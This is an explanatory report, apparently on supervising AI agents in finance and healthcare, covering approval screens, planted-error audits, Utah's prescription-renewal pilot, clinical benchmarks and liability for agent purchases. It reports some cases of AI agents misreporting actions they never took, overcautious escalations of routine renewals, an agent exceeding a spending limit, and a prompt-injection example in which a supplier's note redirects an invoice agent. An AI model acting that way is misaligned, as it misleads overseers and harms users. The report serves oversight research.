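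Some errors are very hard to notice when a person reviews one case at a time. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. Each refusal may look reasonable on its own, so a bank also needs to compare many decisions afterwards to find a pattern.

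People can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Rejecting correct advice to pay an honest supplier delays the payment. The experiment did not test whether people catch problems that the AI fails to mention, as when an agent overlooks a warehouse's note about damaged goods.

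### AllPath: one trading agent, two kinds of review

Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours, but a reviewer may work with the same agent for months. Zhang (2026), in *AllPath*, describes one person's seven and a half weeks with a trading agent. The agent ran on a paper account, which uses live market prices but no real money.

Each of the agent's strategies is a file that contains the reasons for holding a stock and the rules for buying and selling it. A fixed program compares the rules with current prices. Every night, a language model reviews the day and may propose changes to the reasons and rules. The model can't change who must approve a trade or whether a strategy is active.

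Before a change takes effect, code checks that the file is still the version the model read, that the version number increases, and that only the permitted parts change. These checks keep the files consistent but don't assess whether a change is wise.

From 11 to 27 August 2026, the operator reviewed all six changes the agent proposed to its own strategies, approving four and vetoing two. The median wait for a decision was 8.8 hours. The shortest was 11 minutes, and the longest, over a weekend, was more than three days.

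One of the approved changes fixed a serious mistake. The limits on buying Nvidia shares were in percent, while the rest of the file used decimals. The program therefore read a 12% limit as 1,200%, and the limit could never take effect. The agent found the problem, and the operator agreed.

Both vetoed changes would have meant buying shares close to the market price after it had risen. The operator thought the rise in chip stocks was temporary and preferred to wait for lower prices. Both changes had passed the code checks. The vetoes show that a person can apply a view of the market that the agent lacks, but Zhang doesn't report the account's returns, so we can't tell whether that view was correct.

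From the evening of 27 August to 2 October, the agent's changes took effect automatically, usually within about two minutes. The agent made 56 changes in that period, and the code checks rejected none of them. Twenty-four concerned a second account that mirrored the operator's real investments but never placed orders.

The operator could still change the strategies through a chat with the agent, where he approved each change. He used it to remove 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, after a median of eight days. Four of the 11 were the same exit rule, which the agent had added to four strategies at once. A removal doesn't prove that a rule was bad, because the operator may have had other reasons to reorganise a strategy.

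The operator still reviewed the agent's changes, but about a week later. That delay may be acceptable for a rule that rarely triggers a trade, but it would not work for payments, because an American ACH transfer usually can't be recalled after eight days.

Some trades also needed the operator's consent beforehand, which was a drawback when share prices moved quickly. The agent's notes record delays of roughly 20 to 120 minutes on such shares. One rule was meant to sell above $1,050, but the sale went through at $1,038.

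### Failures that passed every check

The most instructive problems in AllPath had little to do with the agent's judgment. All four live strategies were marked as drafts for several days, so the program did not monitor them and their stop-losses, which sell a stock if it falls too far, were never active. Every page showed the strategies as normal.

In another case, the screen showed the time of an order as the time of the trade, so the operator was wrong by 17 hours about when the trade happened. In a third, the broker's system returned a success message without an order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted and marked five single-use rules as used, although the trades did not exist.

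The operator found all three problems himself. Reviewing the agent's proposals more carefully before approving them wouldn't have prevented the problems, because the screens misrepresented the account. Zhang mostly fixed them by changing the display. Unmonitored strategies now carry a permanent warning, and order times and trade times appear in separate columns. The system also now treats a reply without an order number as an error.

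The study covers one operator, who is also the paper's first author. He explained his vetoes partly from memory and helped choose which cases to report. No real money was at stake, so he may also have been more relaxed than a professional trader. Market conditions differed between the two periods, so Zhang doesn't claim that either form of review was safer. A safeguard that would have restored human approval after large losses never triggered, so it remains untested.

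### What an approval request should show

A harmless-looking request can complete a harmful task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reconciles invoices and is allowed to send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead it to copy the full invoice data into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

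The researchers tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 people, 20 for each version. Everyone made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
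| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

For the invoice file, the final version stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, and stating it did not help with violations that depended on several earlier steps.

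Even with the short description, people caught 45% of the unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test. The tasks were different, but how often people saw unsafe requests may explain part of the gap, since Anthropic's testers saw only one each. Hossain and colleagues likewise expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare.

The facts on an approval screen should come from the systems the agent acts on, not from the agent's account of its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people used a Microsoft agent to order food. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed this, but the cart contained only two.

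The same researchers designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test, it helped 12 people find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the display that the agent was right. A firm should therefore judge a new approval screen by how many errors people catch with it rather than by how much they like it.

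AllPath's approval screens show both the current state and the state when the agent proposed the action. In a sample order, a rule to buy AMD shares below $155 triggered at $154.62, but the price has since risen to $164.15. The reviewer can see that the reason for buying no longer applies. Zhang did not test whether these screens improved decisions.

For an invoice, the approval screen could show when the supplier's account last changed, what the company has already paid and whether the warehouse has reported a problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission requests should also show whether the action can be undone.

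### Asking for edits or reasons

A one-click approval leaves no evidence that anyone read the request. IMDA suggests letting people edit an agent's plan before it runs, and requiring them to give a written reason before they approve or reject a high-risk action.

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people accepted more errors when only correcting them took extra effort. If a clerk can approve a payment with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse it, the company may approve more wrong payments. It would be better to make approval harder, for example by requiring the clerk to phone the supplier and type in the last four digits of the new account number before approving a payment, while allowing refusal with one click.

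### Measuring whether reviewers notice errors

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long each review takes. It also recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. A low rejection rate can be a warning sign, but it is hard to interpret when the agent is accurate. If one of a month's 2,000 payments is wrong, a clerk who makes no mistakes rejects only one more payment than a clerk who approves everything without reading it.

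Approval times are more useful at the extremes. A clerk who approves 400 payments in 20 minutes spends an average of three seconds on each, which isn't enough to compare an invoice with an order. The company should measure from when the clerk opens the request. AllPath's median wait of 8.8 hours, for instance, includes the time before the operator looked at the proposal.

Planting errors directly measures how often reviewers catch mistakes. Hsu and colleagues propose occasionally giving reviewers a proposal that is materially wrong and blocking it even if they approve it. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice.

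Suppose the company plants five wrong payments a week among the 500 that a clerk reviews. If the clerk catches 42 of the 60 planted over 12 weeks, the true catch rate is probably between 57% and 81%, a much narrower range than a year of natural errors would give. The clerk also sees an error about once a day instead of once a month, and can learn immediately about any planted error they miss.

The planted errors must resemble real ones, or the clerk will learn to recognise the tests. They must also be harmless if approved. Anthropic's experiment changed only the text on the screen, so nothing dangerous could run if a tester approved a planted error. The experiment shows that planted errors can measure attention, but it did not test whether planting them regularly improves attention.

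### When no reviewer is available

A system that treats silence as consent lets actions through without human approval when reviewers are away, such as at night or on weekends. IMDA's advice to refuse by default prevents this, but it can delay legitimate payments until a reviewer returns. A company that follows this advice needs a deputy for each reviewer and a way to prioritize urgent requests.

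The safest default also depends on the action. Refusing is usually safer when an agent tries to release money, but not when it tries to place a temporary hold on a suspicious transfer. Similarly, AllPath's order-value limits never block a trade that closes an option position, because closing the position reduces risk.

### Classifying an agent by how its approvals work

If people approve an agent's requests by reflex, the oversight described in its official settings may no longer exist in practice. Hsu and colleagues therefore put such an agent in a higher autonomy tier. To keep it in the lower tier, a firm needs records showing that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject proposals.

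Suppose company policy requires a clerk to approve all 400 of an agent's payments, but the clerk spends about three seconds on each, edits none and catches only one in five planted errors. The company then has to assess the agent as if it made most payments by itself. Hsu and colleagues would test whether such an agent asks for help at the right moment, how quickly a person responds and how long that person needs to understand the situation.

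The proposal requires a firm to provide evidence before its oversight can be classified as the stricter form. This stops the firm from relying on an approval step that catches almost nothing. Without the requirement, a firm that never measured its reviewers could look safer than one that measured them and found a problem. To keep the classification, a firm may have to make reviewers stop and engage when a specific warning appears.

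### The case for fewer approvals

When a person reviews only exceptions, errors can be much more common among the items they read. In the earlier example of four forgeries among 4,800 invoices a year, a clerk who read every invoice would see one forgery in 1,200, compared with one in about 28 for a clerk who read only the invoices the model flagged. With only 100 invoices to read a year, the second clerk would also have time to phone each supplier.

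However, fewer approval requests do not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

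| How people gave permission | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Approved only the actions that a model passed on | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance to allow, ask or never allow | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the agent referred most decisions back to them during the day. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. They may have welcomed some of these, since nearly everyone allowed the agent to call the airport. The simulation used no real accounts, and Yan later recruited extra people only for the group that set rules, so assignment to groups wasn't fully random. Even so, a firm limit probably protects a company better than a rule that refers every case to a busy clerk.

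### The case against removing approvals

Reviewers can add information that an automated system lacks. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a small-business lender whose loan officers made the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when a decision relied on soft information, such as an impression of the owner's character, which is hard to express in numbers. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports that a separate field experiment on lending also suggests that complete trust in AI may not be the best strategy.

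Automated checks also miss mistakes. Anthropic's allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Banks may have to keep people involved regardless. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reported that the European Banking Authority has been meeting national regulators to make sure that bankers adequately oversee work done by AI.

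Approval helps the invoice company most on payments where the clerk can find out something the agent can't, for example by phoning a supplier and learning that it never changed banks.

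## What does healthcare show about supervising agents?

A doctor who reviews an agent's work can sometimes learn things the agent can't, just as a clerk can by phoning a supplier. Several ways of organising such reviews have been tested in healthcare, including one in a randomised trial with about 106,000 participants. Healthcare agents still have little independence. One of the systems closest to acting alone renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot, and doctors were still approving every renewal seven months after the pilot began.

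### How clinical actions differ from payments

A company that pays the wrong supplier can often get the money back, but a hospital can't undo a stroke caused by a mistake. A hospital can use the break-even rule only after it decides how much weight to give an injury, and a figure based on lawsuits leaves out most of the harm.

Clinical errors are also harder to discover than financial ones. An unpaid supplier will usually complain within weeks, whereas a missed cancer may go unnoticed for years, and a patient who gets worse on an unsuitable drug may blame the disease. Sometimes competent doctors would choose different treatments, so there is no agreed right answer. Researchers often measure how frequently an AI agrees with a doctor rather than how frequently it is right, but the AI and the doctor can both be wrong.

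Waiting can also injure the patient. A company can usually hold a suspicious invoice for a day, but a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets may come to harm. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of the company behind the pilot, blames 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States on people not taking their medicines as prescribed. He attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription. Pavelle has a product to sell, but leaving patients without their medicines is clearly risky too.

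### Advice, drafts and orders

A clinical agent can give advice, draft an order or carry it out. For a prescription renewal, it might tell the doctor that the drug still seems suitable, prepare the prescription for the doctor to sign, or send it to the pharmacy itself. The same mistake can reach the patient more easily as the agent does more. The doctor would have to write the wrong order after bad advice, but would only have to sign a bad draft, and wouldn't be involved at all if the agent sent the order itself.

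### Utah's prescription renewals

Doctronic's agent handles about 190 commonly prescribed drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The list includes psychiatric drugs and birth control but excludes injections and controlled substances (drugs with a high risk of abuse).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure:

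1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The agent reads the drug and dose, then checks them against Surescripts, a national prescription network.
3. It asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

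The agent may not start a new drug or change a dose. The earlier prescription works much like a payment mandate, because a licensed professional has already chosen the drug and the amount for this patient.

A case goes to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the patient's information conflicts, the case is too complex for the guidelines, or the symptoms suggest a complication. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

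The agreement reduces human review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare describes a second phase in which the company would check only 10% of cases. If each patient made one request, that would mean 100 reviews instead of 1,000. The agreement lets the director of the state's AI office approve changes to the plan in writing.

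Reviewing afterwards is more useful for prescription renewals than for payments. Most patients have already taken the drug for some time, and a doctor who finds a problem on the second day can stop the patient from taking most of a 90-day supply. But the review may come too late if the patient has just started another medicine that makes the next dose dangerous.

### Results from the first phase

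In the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare. In the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. That figure favors the agent because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, and second opinions on the approved ones might have lowered it.

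The agent did not approve the other 28% of requests. Doctors agreed with 69% of its clinical escalations and considered 31% overly cautious. On these figures, for about 6.5% of all requests, the agent approved a renewal that the first doctor was not ready to approve, while up to 9% of all requests went to a doctor unnecessarily. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more requests, which would reduce unnecessary escalations but could also let through more renewals that a doctor would question.

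Doctronic's own physicians made these judgments on a small sample, and the state has begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Where the agent and the doctors disagreed, Doctronic's own analyses rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, and the state did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

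Phase one would be too small to rule out rare harm. If 250 renewals caused no serious injury, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 84. After another 1,000 renewals without a serious injury, it could plausibly be as high as about one in 420.

In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused because a physician still reviewed every decision. That answers the objection for phase one but not for the later phases. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone can't show that the tool is safe to use independently. It also points out that a refill request may be a chance to notice a worsening condition.

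The agent may also lack relevant information because it relies heavily on what patients report. For example, a patient who never heard about an abnormal kidney test can't mention it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's health record. It compared the agent to doctors, who also renew prescriptions without complete information.

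### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has expanded its programme before the first pilot has tested unsupervised renewals. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that the state has let another company, Legion Health, renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. In the same article, the law professor Michelle Mello warns that small approvals can quickly lead to a much larger role for AI. In October 2026 the state added pilots for initial acne prescriptions, further renewals and pelvic floor care plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health are among the organisations that will test tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

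*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's acne service also has three stages of physician review. A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal, because no earlier prescription limits what the agent can order. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the new systems could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, hopes to add test ordering and analysis of the results, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

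### Agents that enter orders in health records

Hospital work usually involves more steps than a renewal. MedAgentBench, a set of 300 physician-written tasks, mostly tests single steps such as finding a laboratory result or placing one order. In 2025 the best model completed 69.67% of them, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. On a revised version, GPT-4.1 completed 91%, and 98% with a memory component, according to *Medmarks* (2026). The revision also gave the agent better instructions, examples and simpler tools, so the improvement did not come from the model alone.

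Longer tasks are much harder for agents. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. An agent might have to read years of notes, interpret test results, prescribe a drug and write up the plan. Code checks whether the right orders are in the record, and language models grade much of the reasoning and writing.

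The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of tasks in a single attempt and 28% in all three attempts. It made about 42 tool calls per task, so even a 98% success rate per call would produce roughly the single-attempt result if mistakes were independent. If every task were equally hard, the model would complete only about 10% of them in all three attempts. It must therefore be fairly dependable on some tasks and poor on others, and knowing which would help a hospital decide what to assign it. The newest models Liu and colleagues tested were from spring 2026.

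| Stage | Share of GPT-5.5's failures | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving data | 10.0% | The agent never requested the relevant record |
| Clinical reasoning | 42.5% | It left out a detail such as a dose or a monitoring plan |
| Carrying out the action | 19.4% | It described the right order in its note but never placed it |
| Documentation | 28.1% | It carried over an earlier error |

An order that exists only in a note is dangerous because the next doctor may assume the patient is getting the treatment. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), some agents that talk to patients made a similar error, claiming to have taken clinical actions without calling the necessary tool. The leading agents passed the safety assessment in 97% to 99% of conversations and the weakest in 56%.

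Agents can also place different orders for the same patient. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models five times on each of 50 MedAgentBench tasks. When its word choice was partly random, the larger model placed orders on 43 tasks, and its orders varied between runs on all 43. On 26 tasks it placed an order in some runs but not in others, and on 28 the code, value or dose changed. On 22 of the 43, the benchmark recorded the same failure in every run even though the orders differed.

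These models are far weaker than the leading ones, so the rates don't apply to a modern hospital agent. But the experiment also exposed a flaw in the benchmark, which never sends the orders to the record system. It only checks that a request is readable and then reports success, even for some orders the real server would reject. AllPath had a similar problem when it recorded trades that did not exist.

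### What an automatic checker needs to see

A hospital could have another model check each order before it takes effect. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, copied correct runs on MedAgentBench and planted one error in each copy, such as a tenfold dose, the wrong patient or a missing laboratory check. Six open models then judged the originals and 416 faulty copies.

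The table shows results for judges told to examine every step. The last two columns give the percentage of faulty runs that judges flagged minus the percentage of correct originals they flagged, so a judge that flags everything scores zero.

| What the judge saw | Correct runs flagged | Extra flags, final answer unchanged | Extra flags, final answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | 54% | −1 | 0 |
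| The above, plus the agent's actions | 39% | 46 | 16 |
| The above, plus the data from the health record | 7% | 81 | 68 |
| The above, plus the agent's reasoning | 6% | 81 | 59 |

The record helped most because it gave judges something to compare the order with. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall and made judges worse at noticing false clinical values, perhaps because a confident explanation makes a wrong number seem plausible.

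Medical training did not help either. MedGemma, a medical version of one of the general models, did worse than the original and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs that were missing a laboratory check.

Together, the judges and a program that applied fixed rules to the full record caught 97% of the planted errors. The rate would probably be lower in practice, because the program checks for several of the errors that Ghafouri planted, such as wrong doses and skipped tests, and real mistakes may be less predictable.

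### Physicians reviewing an AI's interviews

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested human review of guardrailed AMIE, a Google system. One agent interviews the patient by text, a second removes any individual medical advice from the first agent's replies, and a third writes a clinical note and a draft message with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician later reads and edits both, then decides whether to send the message or follow up with the patient directly.

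Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. Each case went to AMIE, to an early-career primary care physician, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all under the same restriction on giving advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the results without knowing who had done the interview.

| Result | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
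|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| First-choice diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Reviewing AMIE's work took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But the reviewers' edits improved the diagnosis in only about four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Independent physicians approved of the final decision in only half of AMIE's cases. When they disapproved, it was usually because they thought the reviewer had not edited the notes properly.

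A reviewer can therefore make an accurate system worse, as in the earlier calculation where a few reviewer mistakes cancelled the benefit of checking invoices. But the reviewers were also useful, because they often added advice to seek more urgent care, which AMIE sometimes left out, and they took responsibility for the decision.

The clinicians were not used to working by text and without giving advice, so the study probably understates their ability. AMIE's notes also contained no planted errors, so the 93.3% acceptance rate doesn't measure whether a reviewer would catch a dangerous mistake.

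### Sending risky scans to two radiologists

The strongest evidence for matching review to risk comes from Swedish breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women tested an alternative in which AI software scored each scan for risk, and only the highest-risk scans went to two radiologists while the rest went to one. The trial tested risk-based review rather than an agent, because radiologists still read every scan and the software took no action.

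AI-supported mammography screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading, with no more false alarms (Gommers et al., 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Interim results had shown a 44% reduction in reading workload, according to a January 2026 ecancer report. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI-supported group, though that difference could be due to chance.

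The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from choosing between one and two readers. The trial followed the women long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed, which a study of agreement between readers couldn't do.

### What more expensive diagnosis adds

Microsoft's MAI-DxO works towards a diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* that October, in which MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from a medical journal. General physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. All the cases were simulated, so the study didn't involve examining real patients or waiting for real scans.

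An earlier paper on MAI-DxO, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025), reported that the standard version diagnosed about 80% of the hard cases with roughly $2,400 of tests per patient. A version that combined several runs reached 85.5% with roughly $7,200. Each additional correct diagnosis therefore cost more than $80,000 in simulated tests. That could be reasonable for a treatable disease that would otherwise kill the patient, but not for a mild rash. Extra tests can also injure patients directly, a risk with no equivalent when an agent rereads an invoice.

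### Reliance on AI and loss of skill

Experience doesn't reliably protect clinicians against automation bias, since even very experienced radiologists followed false AI suggestions. Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills a reviewer needs. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

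The study was observational, so differences between the patients or other changes at the centres might explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital can't count on doctors to take over smoothly when an AI fails. The hospital could have doctors do some cases without the AI, which would maintain their skills and give it independent answers to compare with the AI's.

### What American rules allow

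The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. A 2016 law exempts certain software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the basis for a recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. An agent that sends a prescription renewal to the pharmacy by itself probably doesn't qualify, because no professional reviews the recommendation first.

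State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah's pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA continuing to hold back, and on a 12-month agreement that either the state or the company can end at any time.

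Texas and Wyoming have programmes similar to Utah's for relaxing rules, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. Illinois, by contrast, banned AI in 2025 from making independent therapeutic decisions in mental health care. California lets health insurers refuse treatment as medically unnecessary only if a licensed professional makes the decision.

### Which lessons carry over to finance?

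Utah's renewals are safer than first prescriptions because they repeat a decision that a person has already made. A company can apply the same limit to payments, so an agent could start by paying regular suppliers the usual amount into the same account. Paying a new supplier is more like writing a first prescription and needs a person's judgment.

Ghafouri's results should also apply to payments. A checker needs the purchase order, the delivery note and the bank details from the company's own systems, and it may do better without the agent's explanation. The missing orders in PhysicianBench are another reason to reconcile payments with the bank's own records.

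Companies can set a higher standard of proof for financial agents than Utah has so far set in healthcare. Suppliers' statements will show within weeks whether most payments were correct, and companies can also test an agent cheaply and harmlessly by planting errors. They can therefore require a measured error rate before removing human approval, whereas Utah has had to rely mainly on agreement between the agent and doctors.

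The Swedish trial supports giving risky cases more review, but fraudsters, unlike tumours, adapt to the screening software. Once they learn which invoices get only a light check, they will make their forgeries look like those invoices. A company that copies the Swedish approach should also check a random sample of its low-risk payments and change what it looks for as the fraud changes.

Stopping when unsure is usually the safest default for an invoice agent, but it isn't enough for a clinical agent, which also has to make sure that someone else sees the patient in time.

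## Who answers for an agent's mistake, and what do the rules require?

A doctor who signs a prescription drafted by an agent takes responsibility for it. When an agent buys something by itself, nobody has signed for the purchase, so the buyer, the bank, the shop and the company that supplies the agent can each argue that someone else should pay for a mistake.

Suppose a father asks an agent to buy his daughter a laptop for no more than $500 and gives it access to his debit card. The agent orders a $1,400 gaming laptop. The shop sends what the agent ordered and refuses to take it back.

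### Who bears the loss?

No law in force in the United States, the EU or the UK deals specifically with purchases by AI agents, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that handles payment disputes for merchants. Older payment rules therefore apply, and the result depends on where and how the father paid.

| Payment | Main legal question | Who probably bears the loss |
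|---|---|---|
| American debit card or consumer bank transfer | Did the customer give the agent access to the account? | The customer |
| American credit card | Did the agent have authority, or appear to have it? | The customer, or the shop if the customer can dispute the goods |
| American company's bank transfer | Did the bank follow the agreed security procedure? | The company |
| British or EU consumer payment | Did the customer consent to the payment in the agreed way? | The customer if so, otherwise usually the payment provider |

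Regulation E, which implements a 1978 law on electronic transfers, protects American debit card customers well against thieves. Benton (2025) sets out the limits in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. If a thief had bought the laptop with a stolen card, the father would lose at most $50 by telling the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and up to $500 if he took longer. His liability would be unlimited only for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first theft.

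These limits cover only unauthorised transfers. The definition in eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer gave the card or login, unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. In the official commentary's example, a customer whose relative or co-worker spends more than allowed bears the whole loss. If the same applies to software, the father has to pay the full $1,400. He may also lose because he now has a laptop, and a transfer counts as unauthorised only if the customer gets no benefit from it.

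Lawyers disagree about how settled the law is on whether the customer or the bank answers for an agent's mistake. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, treats the question as largely settled in the bank's favour. The banks' own trade association is less sure. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), it is unclear whether a customer who connects an agent to an account has handed over an "access device" in the legal sense. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks could have to cover some mistakes by agents, because Regulation E also counts an "incorrect" transfer as an error. It is doubtful whether that includes a payment the bank carried out exactly as the agent requested.

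A credit card would give the father a better chance because he could also dispute goods that he did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. If he won such a dispute, the shop would usually bear the loss. A claim that the purchase was unauthorized could still fail, because the card rules exclude purchases by someone with "apparent" authority, meaning someone who reasonably seems to have permission. Goodwin thinks this arguably includes an agent that exceeds its limits.

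The invoice company has less protection than the father. Under state laws on commercial transfers, a company and its bank can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the company is generally bound by the payment even if nobody authorised it. So if the company's agent pays the wrong supplier through that procedure, the company can't expect its bank to cover the loss.

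British law treats a payment as authorised if the payer consented in the way agreed with the payment provider. The provider usually bears the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Britain based its rules on the EU's payment directive, PSD2, which uses the same basic test. But Payment Expert (2025) points out that PSD2, Regulation E and Britain's scheme for reimbursing scam victims all assume that a human makes the decision. It is unclear, for example, how the British scheme would treat a scam that fooled the agent while its owner was asleep. The Treasury asked whether the rules on consent and liability need to change for agents in a consultation that closed on 6 October 2026. By mid-November it had not published its response.

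### Why "authorised" is the disputed word

The father gave the agent access to his card, set a $500 limit, and never saw the order. Each fact suggests a different answer to whether he authorised the purchase. In a dispute, for example, the bank can cite the access while he cites the limit. As with the shirt in Luitel's example, both sides' records can be accurate without settling the dispute.

Better records would help the father because he set a clear limit, but they would help less when the instruction doesn't cover the problem. Goodwin describes an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, in which the passenger must clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket meets every condition the customer set, but the customer could argue that it obviously had to be usable.

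The father could also try to recover the money from the agent's provider. A human agent has to follow instructions and act loyally. But the usual legal definition of an agent requires someone who can agree to act for another, and lawyers disagree about whether software qualifies. If it doesn't, it may not owe the father any loyalty, even if its provider earns a commission on expensive laptops. He might still sue the provider under the contract or product liability law, though if he had built the agent himself, there might be nobody to sue. Participants at a 2025 Consumer Bankers Association meeting doubted that many people would sue over small sums, because lawyers are expensive and most online services require arbitration.

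### What banks, merchants and consumer advocates want

Banks argue that they can see a payment but not the instruction behind it. Wells Fargo told customers in November 2026 that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) reports similar positions at Citi, PNC and Citizens.

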